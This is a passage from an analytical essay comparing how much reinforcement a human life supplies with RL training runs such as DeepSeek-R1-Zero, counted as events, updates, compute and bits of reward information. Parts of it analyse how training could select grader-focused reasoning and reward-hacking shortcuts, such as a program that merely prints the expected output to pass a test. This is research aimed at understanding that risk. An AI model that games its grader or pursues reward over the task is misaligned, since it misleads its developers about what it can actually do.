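The split is clearer for a language model. Generating attempts takes 2N of the 8N operations per token, or about a quarter of R1-Zero's arithmetic. Leaving out the attempts would lower R1-Zero's total only from 1.6 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. It would also be odd to leave them out but count a pianist's hours at the keyboard, since both are practice.

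Reward makes a bigger difference than practice. Much of what the brain learns, such as what a face looks like or which word is likely to come next, doesn't obviously depend on reward. The nearest counterpart in a language model is pretraining, so a fair comparison should include both kinds of learning or exclude both. With everything included, a 32-year life uses about a third as much computation as DeepSeek's model and a five-hundredth as much as Grok 4.

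With only reward-driven learning included, the result depends on an unknown fraction:

| Share of brain computation assigned to learning from reward | FLOP in 32 years | Compared with R1-Zero's 1.6 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10²⁴ | 63 times as much |
| A tenth | 10²³ | 6 times as much |
| A hundredth | 10²² | 0.6 times as much |
| A thousandth | 10²¹ | 0.06 times as much |

The last row roughly corresponds to counting only the striatum, which contains about one in a thousand of the brain's neurons. That seems too strict, because dopamine also reaches the cortex, and the striatum uses information processed by the rest of the brain to learn which actions to favour. The count for R1-Zero is much less strict. It includes every operation in every layer, although the reward enters only as a multiplier at the end. By the same standard, when a teacher says "well done" to a child, the computation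 the child used to read the question, search for an answer and say it would all count towards learning from that praise.

A person also uses more computation per judgment than R1-Zero. R1-Zero used about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per scored answer, equal to three seconds of brain activity at Carlsmith's central rate. A person who hears approval or disapproval 19 times an hour receives one judgment about every three minutes, in which the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations at that rate. A life can therefore contain about as many judged outcomes as R1-Zero's run while using far more computation.

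### Is computation a measure of optimization?

A bolder claim is that computation simply measures how much optimization a learner has undergone. On this view, a learner's *cumulative optimization power* is

P = C × T

where C is the computation in each step of learning and T is the number of steps. The claim is that a learner's general ability rises with P, provided that its learning algorithm is flexible and efficient and that its size suits the amount of data.

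Estimates for animals offer some support, because they put four species in the order that most people probably would. At 100 operations per second for each synapse, a honey bee with a billion synapses would perform 10¹⁷ operations in the roughly one million seconds it takes to mature. Similar calculations give about 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a person by the age of 30. GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³, falls between the raven and the person.

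These totals are rough. The rate of 100 operations per second is at least 100 times Carlsmith's estimate of the average firing rate, and the human total is ten times the lifetime anchor. It is also hard to say whether a program that writes essays but can't build a nest is more or less able than a raven.

But P doesn't separate reward from other kinds of learning, which is the main difficulty for the argument from intensity. GPT-3 learned only to predict text, with no reinforcement learning. Its training still took 3 × 10²³ operations, around 20 times as many as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning by the estimate from answers. A high P can therefore make a system more capable without any selection for reward.

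Computation could still matter indirectly, by making a system more capable. A more capable system can more easily work out how it is scored in training. Premise 1, that enough optimization for reward makes reward-seeking likely, depends partly on that ability. Pretraining computation counts for this purpose too.

The lifetime anchor raises another problem, because the same learning can take very different amounts of computation. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a response to Cotra, Byrnes used the anchor to argue that AI could become cheap to train. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on an understandable but undiscovered learning algorithm, very different from today's neural networks. If people found it, he thought they could plausibly train a transformative system for less than $10 million.

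Cotra had objected that if a lifetime's worth of computation were enough, some company would already have built such a system, since the largest training run of 2019 was only about ten times smaller. Byrnes replied that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody knows. He also rejected one of her reasons for setting the requirement a thousand times above the anchor, which was that human inventions are less efficient than natural ones. Carlsmith's estimate is in FLOP, so it already allows for the inefficiency of doing a brain's work on a computer, and multiplying by another thousand for this reason would count that inefficiency twice. As an example of the inefficiency, Byrnes calculated that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second might use 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts.

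He expects the true requirement to fall below the anchor once programmers refine the algorithm. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons do little more than produce a repeating rhythm. Simulating every neuron and connection in such a circuit takes far more arithmetic than calculating a sine wave, which a programmer can do in one line.

Byrnes's conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions, which he says he doesn't exactly believe. If the brain's learning relies on many mechanisms that resist such shortcuts, there may be no compact algorithm to find. His objection about double counting is also strongest for an algorithm that learns as quickly as a person. Today's models need much more data, and a conversion from neurons to FLOP doesn't account for that difference.

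The amount of computation can change without changing what is learned. Suppose a programmer could reproduce a person's learning with 10²² operations instead of 10²⁴. The person's lifetime total would fall a hundredfold, but their meals, reprimands and resulting ambitions would be the same. Engineers could likewise raise the computation in a training run by recalculating results they could have stored, and the model would learn the same things. Computation is a better guide when two runs use the same algorithm and network size, because extra computation then usually means more attempts or longer ones, but a brain and a language model differ in both algorithm and size.

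## How much does one reward tell the learner?

Two learners can receive the same number of rewards and get very different amounts of information from them. A student who passes 99 tests in 100 can predict nearly every result, so she learns less from each one, on average, than a student who passes half. Information theory measures this information in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

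DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 5.3 million rewards for correctness, each carrying at most one bit, for a total of at most about 0.7 megabytes, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. A human life may supply hundreds of times as much reward information, but that is a guess, because the best-known estimates of human memory and behaviour don't measure it.

### The entropy of a pass or fail

An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more. If a model gets 1% of its answers right, a pass carries 6.64 bits and a fail only 0.0145. Passes are rare, so the average mark carries

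0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

This average is the *entropy* of the mark. For any success rate *p*, it is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

| Success rate | Average bits per mark | Total for 5.3 million marks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5.3 million |
| 20% or 80% | 0.72 | 3.8 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2.5 million |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 430,000 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 61,000 |

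In the addition example, 4 of 16 answers were right. At this 25% success rate, each mark carries 0.81 bits, so the group carries 13 bits out of a possible 16.

The same formula changes the comparison between the families that Hart and Risley observed. Children in professional families heard 37 encouragements and prohibitions an hour, but 32 of them were encouragements, so each remark carried only 0.57 bits. Children in families on welfare heard 16, in a more even mix that carried 0.90 bits each. The totals are 21 and 14 bits an hour, so a 2.3-fold difference in events becomes a 1.5-fold difference in information. (This counts only whether the remark was positive or negative. "Don't touch that, it's hot" also tells the child why.)

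Thinking Machines gives a short proof that entropy limits what a model can learn from its rewards because of how the algorithm uses them. Each answer's contribution to the update is a direction of weight change multiplied by an advantage. The direction depends only on the model and its answer, so it would be the same under any scoring rule. Only the advantage depends on the rule, and no later calculation can add information about the rule, so the update can't carry more information about what earns reward than the advantage does.

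The same post put the ceiling for R1-Zero's training at 5.3 million bits. Including the format reward would double this, but that reward adds almost no information once a model follows the format reliably. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) gives a lower ceiling of log₂(K + 1) bits for a group of K answers. This is 4.1 bits for a group of 16, which would reduce R1-Zero's total to 1.4 million. The lower ceiling applies when the learner receives only the number of correct answers. R1-Zero's algorithm also used which answers were correct, so 16 bits per group is the safer ceiling.

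A model can also learn far less than the ceiling allows. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes training a small model to put words into categories. When the model received 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, its average reward was still about zero after 100,000 episodes, a nominal ceiling of 100,000 bits, because it almost never produced a match to learn from. When it instead received partial credit for answers close in meaning, its average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5.

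### How much computation does each bit take?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In pretraining, every token of text shows the model what it should have predicted. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A model that already knows a lot about language can guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that a token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

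A reasoning model may instead write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one mark. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord thinks long programming tasks could take a million tokens or more, which would lower the figure to less than one bit per million tokens.

The comparison is clearer when split into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Pretraining takes 6N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, and reinforcement learning takes about 8N. For R1-Zero's network, with answers of an assumed 10,000 tokens, this gives:

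| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | A token | An answer |
| Operations per sample | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits per sample | About 3 | At most 1 |
| Operations per bit | 7 × 10¹⁰ | At least 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Reinforcement learning therefore needs at least 40,000 times as much computation per bit. Most of the gap comes from the first factor, since an answer takes 13,000 times as much computation as a token. The second factor multiplies the gap by only three at a success rate of 50%, but by 37 at a success rate of 1%, which brings the total to about 500,000.

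Worked solutions, by contrast, carry the most information about questions the model can't yet answer. According to *sft v rl*, a correct example can carry log₂(1/p) bits. At a success rate p of 1%, this is 6.6 bits, compared with 0.08 for a mark. The advantage disappears if the developer gets the example by letting the model try until it succeeds. That takes about 100 attempts, so each attempt yields less than 0.07 bits.

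Ord's figure for pretraining may be too high as a measure of what a model retains. He checked it against GPT-4, assuming a trillion parameters, or about 30 trillion bits of storage, and 10 trillion tokens of training text, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. But networks seem to use only part of their storage. Tan, Du and Feng (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026) trained a small model to memorize random sequences, which can't be compressed, and found that it stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.4 bits per token, which is still 4,000 times the per-token ceiling for a 10,000-token answer with a single mark.

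### Why a few bits can change a model so much

Reinforcement learning nevertheless works quickly on language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post its author calls speculative, notes that a model can improve substantially within ten updates. Ten updates use only about 5,000 marks at R1-Zero's batch size.

The blogger explains that most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with success at a task. For example, a model learns whether a writer preferred "therefore" or "so", which rarely affects whether a proof is correct. A reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is about success. Ord makes a similar concession, contrasting the value of knowing whether a task succeeded with that of knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

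The blogger assumes that the reward perfectly matches the task. If it doesn't, the learner gets equally precise information about the wrong behaviour. For example, when a test accepts a program that merely prints the expected output, each such pass reinforces that shortcut. Reward-seeking becomes a concern in exactly these cases, so a reward that conveys information efficiently can still strengthen the wrong motives.

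One mark can also affect thousands of choices. If a model writes a 10,000-token answer and passes, the update makes every choice in that answer more likely. The mark's one bit is enough because the answer already contains the behaviour to strengthen. Someone at a fork in the road likewise needs only one bit to choose between left and right, even if each road has a hundred further turns.

Tan and colleagues measured this effect on three-digit addition. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on 2,000 sums, either by imitation of the correct answers or by reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail marks. Both methods reached about 95% accuracy. They then calculated how many fewer bits each model needed to encode the answers to its training sums than the answers to comparable sums it had not seen, and corrected for the same difference in models trained on other sums. The imitation model had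 stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the reinforcement-learning model about 57. A pass mark contains no digits, but it reinforced the correct digits that the model had often written itself.

A separate task asked questions about made-up personnel records. Some answers, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user, were secrets that the model could give only from memory. Imitation stored 92% of the information in these codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, even when a code appeared 64 times in the training set. For each code that appeared that often, the model made 1,536 guesses, of which at most ten were right. The experiment used one small model and two artificial tasks, but it supports the general view that this kind of reinforcement learning can readily strengthen what a model already does and has great difficulty teaching it something it almost never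 does.

The same limit may explain why pretraining matters so much. The blogger argues that reinforcement learning works when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, and that it could not teach a language from scratch. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers often train the model on text that resembles the target tasks, so that some attempts succeed from the start. Older game-playing systems had no such preparation and needed enormous amounts of play.

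Morris and colleagues raised a model's score on school mathematics from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which shows how few bits a large improvement can require. The training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 marks. Those marks could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers could hold only 208.

Those 208 bits were enough partly because the model already had most of the necessary knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest it may mainly have learned a different style, such as writing longer answers. It belongs to the Qwen family, whose pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. The experiments covered only mathematics, so other skills may need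 more.

### Getting more than one bit from an attempt

The simplest way for developers to get more information from each attempt is to choose questions of suitable difficulty. Microsoft AI kept questions that its model answered correctly between about 10% and 80% of the time, so each mark carried at least 0.47 bits. Games against an equally strong opponent provide suitable difficulty automatically, since each side wins about half of them.

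Scores with more levels can also carry more information. A score with eight equally likely levels carries 3 bits, and a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The practical gain depends on the task. In the word-sorting experiment, the model learned only when it received partial credit. But *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports only a marginal gain from scoring answers by the share of their claims that were supported, rather than as 0 or 1. Partial credit probably matters most when full success is rare.

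If a grader scores every step of an answer, the information can grow with the number of steps. A critic network that predicts the final mark produces a signal for every token, but it learned what counts as success from those final marks, so its signals can't contain more information about the scoring rule than the marks did. The critic's signals help the algorithm work out which parts of the answer deserved the credit.

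Imitation of a better system, often called *distillation*, gives the learner a target at every token. AlphaGo Zero did something similar with its own play, training its network to match the probabilities that a look-ahead search assigned to each possible move. Every position therefore gave it far more information than the final win or loss could. Other systems learn to predict what they will observe next and build a model of the world. For these reasons, Thinking Machines cautions that one bit per episode may limit only policy-gradient methods, not reinforcement learning in general.

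People also learn from much more than outcomes. A founder whose company fails gets one bit from the failure itself, but she has spent years watching customers, employees and competitors. She could have learned most of the same things if the company had succeeded.

### How many bits does a person get from reward?

Two often-quoted estimates of human information don't isolate what people learn from reward. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. He based this on measurements of how quickly people take in and lose information, and on how much memory various tasks require.

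*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* points out that this approach avoids guessing how much each synapse stores. Such guesses give far larger numbers. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by about 5 bits each gives an upper limit of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, half a million times Landauer's estimate.

Landauer's total includes everything a person remembers, such as faces, tunes and the way to the station, much of which needs no reward to learn. The total also isn't an upper limit on the information that rewards provide, because a child may learn from a thousand corrections and later forget every one. By contrast, we counted all of R1-Zero's marks, whether or not they had a lasting effect.

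The other estimate comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, based on activities such as typing, speaking, memorizing digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses take in at least a billion bits per second, so nearly all of that input has no effect on the task at hand. Some researchers dispute that the brain works so slowly.

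*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that when someone types, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, while variations that leave the text the same do not count. The 10-bit figure therefore measures the choices a person makes, not how much feedback they receive. A typist copying a familiar letter produces about 10 bits a second even if no one reads it. At that rate, 80 years of waking life would produce 17 billion bits of behaviour.

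A direct estimate has to start from rewards. If a person heard spoken approval or disapproval throughout life at the rate toddlers did in the working-class families, they would hear it 8.9 million times. At 0.95 bits each, these instances would carry 8.5 million bits, a little more than R1-Zero's ceiling.

Internal signals could add much more. If we guess that a person has one reward prediction error per second and that each carries one bit, the lifetime total is 1.7 billion bits, about 320 times R1-Zero's ceiling. The rate is within the range of the rodent dopamine recordings, but no measurement supports the figure of one bit.

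| Quantity | Bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's marks | At most 5.3 million | Reward information |
| Spoken approval and disapproval | 8.5 million | Reward information, at a toddler's rate for life |
| Long-term memory | 1 billion | Everything an adult remembers |
| Prediction errors, one a second | 1.7 billion | A guess at reward information |
| A hypothetical run of 4 billion episodes | At most 4 billion | Reward information |
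| Behaviour at 10 bits a second | 17 billion | Choices that affect a task |

The guess would be too high if most prediction errors are themselves predictable. For example, a person who eats the same breakfast every day learns little from the fortieth spoonful. At 0.08 bits per error and the lowest dopamine rate, 3.4 a minute, the total would be under 8 million bits. The guess would be too low if the brain distinguishes many sizes of error. At 3 bits per error and the highest rate, 2.5 a second, the total would be nearly 13 billion bits.

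The guess for prediction errors could also count the wrong kind of event. A prediction error combines a reward with the person's own expectations, much as a critic's signals do. When a light makes a monkey expect juice, the burst of dopamine signals that juice is coming, but adds nothing to what the monkey already knew about whether juice is good. Counting every such burst as new information about what is rewarding would inflate the total, perhaps greatly. If we count only judgments from other people, a life and R1-Zero's run supply close to the same amount of information. On either count, R1-Zero doesn't support premise 2 of the argument from intensity, that a life supplies much less optimization than a run. A run of 4 billion episodes would supply hundreds of times as much information as a lifetime of spoken judgments, but only about twice the guess for prediction errors.

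### Selecting a motive that is already there

The number of bits in the rewards limits what they can teach. With *n* bits, a learner can single out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, so R1-Zero's rewards could not have taught it an encyclopedia's worth of unrelated facts. If reward-seeking were a complicated set of ideas that training had to specify from scratch, the amount of information in the rewards could matter a great deal.

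But selecting something that already exists is cheap. Suppose a pretrained model reasons about how to satisfy its grader in one attempt out of every 1,000. Singling out that kind of attempt takes about 10 bits. If the model does so once in a million attempts, it takes 20. (These bits describe a change in behaviour, which researchers measure with KL divergence, and the rewards needed to bring it about may carry many more.)

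How fast this happens depends on how much better the grader-focused attempts score. If they pass 60% of the time and others pass 50%, and each round of training makes every kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its success, the odds of grader-focused reasoning rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 38 rounds, it appears in half of all attempts. If it scores no better than the alternatives, millions of further bits won't favour it. If the model never reasons this way, rewards can't strengthen the habit, just as reinforcement learning could not teach the secret codes that a model hardly ever guessed.

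The same reasoning applies to people. Most people sometimes think about how to win praise or pleasure for its own sake, and even the lowest estimate of the information they get from reward over a lifetime is millions of bits. Too little information is therefore a poor explanation for why most people don't live for reward. A better explanation would have to show that such thoughts seldom earned more reward than the alternatives, or that something else in the brain kept them from taking over.

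## How much do the results depend on the assumptions?

Depending on the assumptions, a training run could contain anywhere from about a thousandth as many reinforcement events as a human life to about 100,000 times as many. The estimates range from 29,000 to 4.2 billion events for a life and from 5.3 million to 4 billion for a run. The lowest ratio compares the lowest estimate for a run with the highest for a life, and the highest ratio compares the highest estimate for a run with the lowest for a life.

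The table gives the same calculation for all four measures. The "large run" is the hypothetical one with 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, 100 billion active parameters and 30,000-token answers. It represents the leading closed models of 2026.

| Measure | Life, low | Life, high | Run, low | Run, high | Run ÷ life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 29,000: one memorable outcome a day | 4.2 billion: one dopamine transient for each mouse-length unit of behaviour | 5.3 million: every answer in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run | 4 billion: every answer in the large run | 0.001 to 100,000 |
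| Weight updates | 29,000: one per memorable outcome | 4.2 billion: one per transient | 10,400: R1-Zero, 512 answers per update | 570,000: large run, 7,040 answers per update | 0.000002 to 20 |
| Learning compute (FLOP) | 10²²: 32 years at 10¹³ a second | 2.5 × 10²⁶: 80 years at 10¹⁷ a second | 10²²: R1-Zero, if answers averaged 6,000 tokens | 10²⁶: the large run's assumed budget | 0.00004 to 10,000 |
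| Reward information (bits) | 8 million: 3.4 prediction errors a minute, 0.08 bits each | 13 billion: 2.5 a second, 3 bits each | 5.3 million: R1-Zero, one bit per answer | 4 billion: large run, one bit per answer | 0.0004 to 500 |

Every row includes ratios above and below 1, so none of the four measures puts one learner ahead under all assumptions.

The extremes are less plausible than the middle because they mix units. The ratio of 100,000 comes from comparing a person who learns from one outcome a day with a model that learns from every answer it writes. The ratio of 0.001 comes from comparing a mouse's half-second movements with answers thousands of words long. If we count only outcomes that somebody or something else judges, a life contains between 400,000 events (if spoken feedback stopped at age four) and 17 million (at the professional families' rate for 80 years). R1-Zero's run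 then has between 0.3 and 13 times as many events as a life, and the large run has between 240 and 10,000 times as many.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the result. The starting ratio is 0.6, which is R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers divided by 8.9 million spoken judgments in a lifetime. The last column gives the size of each change in orders of magnitude.

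| Assumption | Change | Effect on run ÷ life | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an event in a life | From a memorable outcome to a dopamine transient | 180 → 0.001 | 5.2 |
| Which run | From R1-Zero to the large run | 0.6 → 450 | 2.9 |
| All behaviour or one skill | From all spoken judgments to one professional's games of Go, both compared with AlphaGo Zero | 0.6 → 98 | 2.3 |
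| Length of an episode | From 30,000 to a million tokens, in the large run | 450 → 14 | 1.5 |
| Period of life | From 80 years to the first 18 | 0.6 → 2.6 | 0.6 |

The full eight orders of magnitude in the events row come from how a human event is defined and which training run is chosen. The definition of an event matters just as much for the model, since counting tokens instead of questions raises R1-Zero's total by another 5.2 orders of magnitude. Using small units for both learners, or large units for both, cancels much of this variation.

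The choice of run matters more as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains in ability were coming from more reinforcement-learning compute and that laboratories were focused on scaling it. R1-Zero, an open run from early 2025, is therefore a poor guide to the systems that the argument from intensity is mainly about. But its total comes from published figures, while the large run's comes from an assumed budget, and a tenfold error in that budget would change the ratio tenfold. Microsoft AI's run falls between the two. At a hypothetical 5,000 steps, it would contain four to seven times as many judged outcomes as a human lifetime.

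Episode length affects only totals calculated from a budget, because R1-Zero's answers have already been counted. The period of life included has the smallest effect on the count. But it could matter if people form most of their motives before adulthood, because the later 62 years would then add events that have little influence on those motives.

The assumptions rank differently for compute. The brain's operations per second are uncertain by four orders of magnitude, and the choice of training run contributes another 3.8. The definition of an event has no effect, because the brain does the same amount of computation however events are counted.

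### A matched case: the game of Go

Comparing a single skill avoids much of the problem with definitions, since a game of Go ends in a win or a loss for both people and machines. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) estimated that Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, had played about 50,000 games in his life. They estimated that AlphaGo had played between 30 million and 100 million games against itself, or 600 to 2,000 times as many. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, repeats the 50,000 and 100 million figures as background to one of its questions.

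Fifty thousand games is about five a day for 27 years, so most of them must have been practice or casual games. Lee's lifetime total would be about two-thirds the size of the collection used in *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020), which contains 73,522 games by professional players from 1940 to early 2017. If only 2,000 (a made-up number) of his games were serious enough to teach him much, the ratios would be 25 times as high.

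AlphaGo Zero, the later version that learned without human games, played 98 times as many games as Lee in its three-day run and 580 times as many in its 40-day run. Counting moves instead of games only doubles the three-day ratio, from 98 to 196, because AlphaGo Zero played both sides. At 200 moves a game, Lee made about 5 million moves of his own, and AlphaGo Zero made 980 million in three days.

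The number of games is still a poor guide to how well a player has learned. The original AlphaGo had also studied 30 million moves by human experts, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Yet ZME Science reports that it lost all 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for three days. AlphaGo Zero had a better algorithm, so it became the stronger player after learning from far fewer games.

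Comparing computation instead of the number of games gives a different result. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that DeepMind's main reported Go run for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used about 41 chip-years. If these were Google's first-generation chips, which could do at most 92 trillion simple operations a second, the run used at most 1.2 × 10²³ operations. If Lee's games took an hour each and his brain performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, it performed about 1.8 × 10²³ operations while playing them. So AlphaZero may have played hundreds of times as many games as Lee with no more computation.

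This result also depends on the algorithm. The same 2019 paper introduced KataGo, a program that also starts from random play, and found it at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that had trained a Go program over several years. It concluded that AlphaZero's methods could be made much more efficient. A ratio for Go therefore describes one person and one program, and a better program could change it tenfold within a couple of years.

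Lee's games are also only part of what prepared him. He could study other people's games, listen to teachers and think about positions away from the board. Lake and colleagues emphasize abilities that appear early in childhood, before anyone learns a game. Infants expect objects to persist and stay in one piece, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can infer what the player is trying to reach and avoid, without earning or losing a point. Lake and colleagues call these abilities "start-up software" and leave open whether children inherit them or learn them early.

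### Does evolution belong in the human total?

If children inherit such abilities, one could argue that human training began long before birth. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made this case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Karpathy thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and he calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that gave animals their starting point. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining and reinforcement learning both lie somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He said language models start from random weights, while a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs.

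Steven Byrnes rejects the comparison between evolution and pretraining. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compared the human genome to the code that programmers write for a learning system, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. On this view, evolution corresponds to the engineers because it designed the learning algorithm and the rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a compatible account, in which evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error for a learner to reduce) that may train different parts of the cortex.

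Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction and adds an argument about speed. He calculates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at a conservative two per second, while evolution takes one step per generation. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only humans pass on much of what they learn, through culture, which children acquire by ordinary learning.

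The size of the genome is the best evidence for Byrnes and Pope. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. That is about one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. Byrnes later conceded that counting synapses overstates how much information a brain stores, since a perfectly regular grid of synapses would contain none, but he thinks the conclusion holds even under very cautious assumptions. Dwarkesh Patel made the same argument about the genome's size to Karpathy, who agreed that DNA can't list the strength of every connection and said that it must instead encode learning algorithms, through some "miraculous compression".

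Byrnes defended his distinction again in the comments on *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*. A commenter argued that the folds of the cortex restrict what each area can learn, so evolution supplies something like a pretrained model that experience fine-tunes. Byrnes replied with an example from image recognition. A convolutional network has to look for the same small patterns all over a picture and a fully connected network does not, so the two learn different things from the same data. But a convolutional network with random weights has not been pretrained. The commenter accepted that evolution does not supply working synaptic weights and that "pretraining" was the wrong word.

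The zebra shows that evolution can also supply finished behaviour. Byrnes allows for this, since he thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus contain inborn circuits that don't learn, such as the one that triggers vomiting. He compares that circuit to a thermostat, which switches on the heating without any understanding of heat. Whether such circuits count as prior optimization depends partly on how the term is defined, because natural selection certainly shaped them.

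For the argument from intensity, Byrnes's and Pope's classification fits better. Natural selection favoured genes that left descendants, and those genes helped determine what people find rewarding, but it did not reward individual learners. If evolution counts towards the human total, then the years that engineers spent discarding designs and adjusting reward functions should count towards the model's total too. Evolution could also have worked against reward-seeking, because an ancestor who cared more about pleasure than about feeding its children would probably have left fewer descendants. Adding evolution to the human total would then treat selection against reward-seeking as more of the training that produces it.

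That possibility supports the critic of Turner's essay, but it would be a difference in the kind of training, which a higher count of reinforcement events cannot measure.

### Does pretraining belong in the model's total?

Pretraining contains no reinforcement events, because the model doesn't choose an action and then receive feedback on how well it worked. But pretraining does supply the habits and knowledge that reinforcement learning later selects from.

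Counting pretraining would also require counting what a person learns by seeing and hearing, and estimates of that are even less settled than estimates of reward. The original post in *Data and “tokens”* multiplied the number of sensory receptors by their firing rates and got 159 petabytes by age 30, nearly all of it from vision. At five bytes per token, that is about 32,000 trillion tokens. Commenters objected that the eye discards most of its data before sending anything to the brain, and that the optic nerves carry only 1 to 10 megabits a second. The post's author then revised the total to about 157 trillion tokens, using 10 megabits a second and allowing for sleep.

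The comparison of pretraining with perception is as sensitive to the choice of unit as the comparison of rewards. By the revised estimate, a 30-year-old has taken in about 11 times as much data as the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. By the original estimate, it is 2,000 times as much, and with the lower figure for the optic nerves, the two are about equal. But Amodei points out that nobody encounters trillions of words. Assuming a person hears or reads 30,000 words a day, they reach 330 million by age 30, and V3's training text is about 45,000 times as long.

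The next table shows how much either addition would change the ratio of R1-Zero's run to a human lifetime. The starting figures use spoken judgments as the human events, one update per judgment, and Carlsmith's central rate for compute.

| Measure | Reinforcement learning ÷ life | With evolution added to the life | With pretraining added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 0.6 | 0.009 | 1.7 million |
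| Weight updates | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.03 |
| Learning compute | 0.016 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.3 |
| Information | 0.6 | 0.0009 | 5 million |

For evolution, the first two rows assume 600 million generations of ancestors, one a year since the first nervous systems, and count each generation as one event and one update. The compute row uses Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, most of which belonged to animals that were not human ancestors. The information row adds the whole genome, although much of it has nothing to do with the brain. For pretraining, the table counts every token as an event carrying 3 bits and assumes 60 million tokens per update. It adds nothing for human perception, so the event and information ratios in the last column are lopsided.

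Counting evolution on the human side changes the compute ratio by 17 orders of magnitude but the information ratio by fewer than three. Evolution involved vast numbers of animals, but whatever their lives contributed to a person's inborn nature had to pass through less than a gigabyte of DNA. Anyone who includes evolution therefore needs to say whether they are counting the compute it used or the information a newborn inherits from it.

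Including pretraining in the compute total is more reasonable, because the brain's total already includes every kind of learning. If a developer splits compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, including pretraining only doubles the ratio.

### Which orderings survive?

Even at one weight update a day, a person would make more updates in a lifetime than R1-Zero made during reinforcement learning. The large run made more updates than a person would only if the person makes fewer than about 20 a day. With pretraining included, R1-Zero made more only if the person makes fewer than nine a day. Both thresholds are far below the rate at which people seem to learn from experience.

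The large run would contain seven times as many judged outcomes as a human lifetime even if its episodes averaged a million tokens and the person heard feedback at the professional families' rate for 80 years. Under those conditions, the person would have more only if the run's budget were below about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The large run uses at least as much compute as the first 32 years of life across Carlsmith's whole plausible range. An 80-year life uses more than the run only near the top of that range. Adding evolution's compute to the human total reverses this ordering completely, so the ordering depends on treating evolution as the designer of the learner.

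In the matched case, AlphaGo Zero would still have played about ten times as many games as Lee even if the estimate for Lee were ten times too low.

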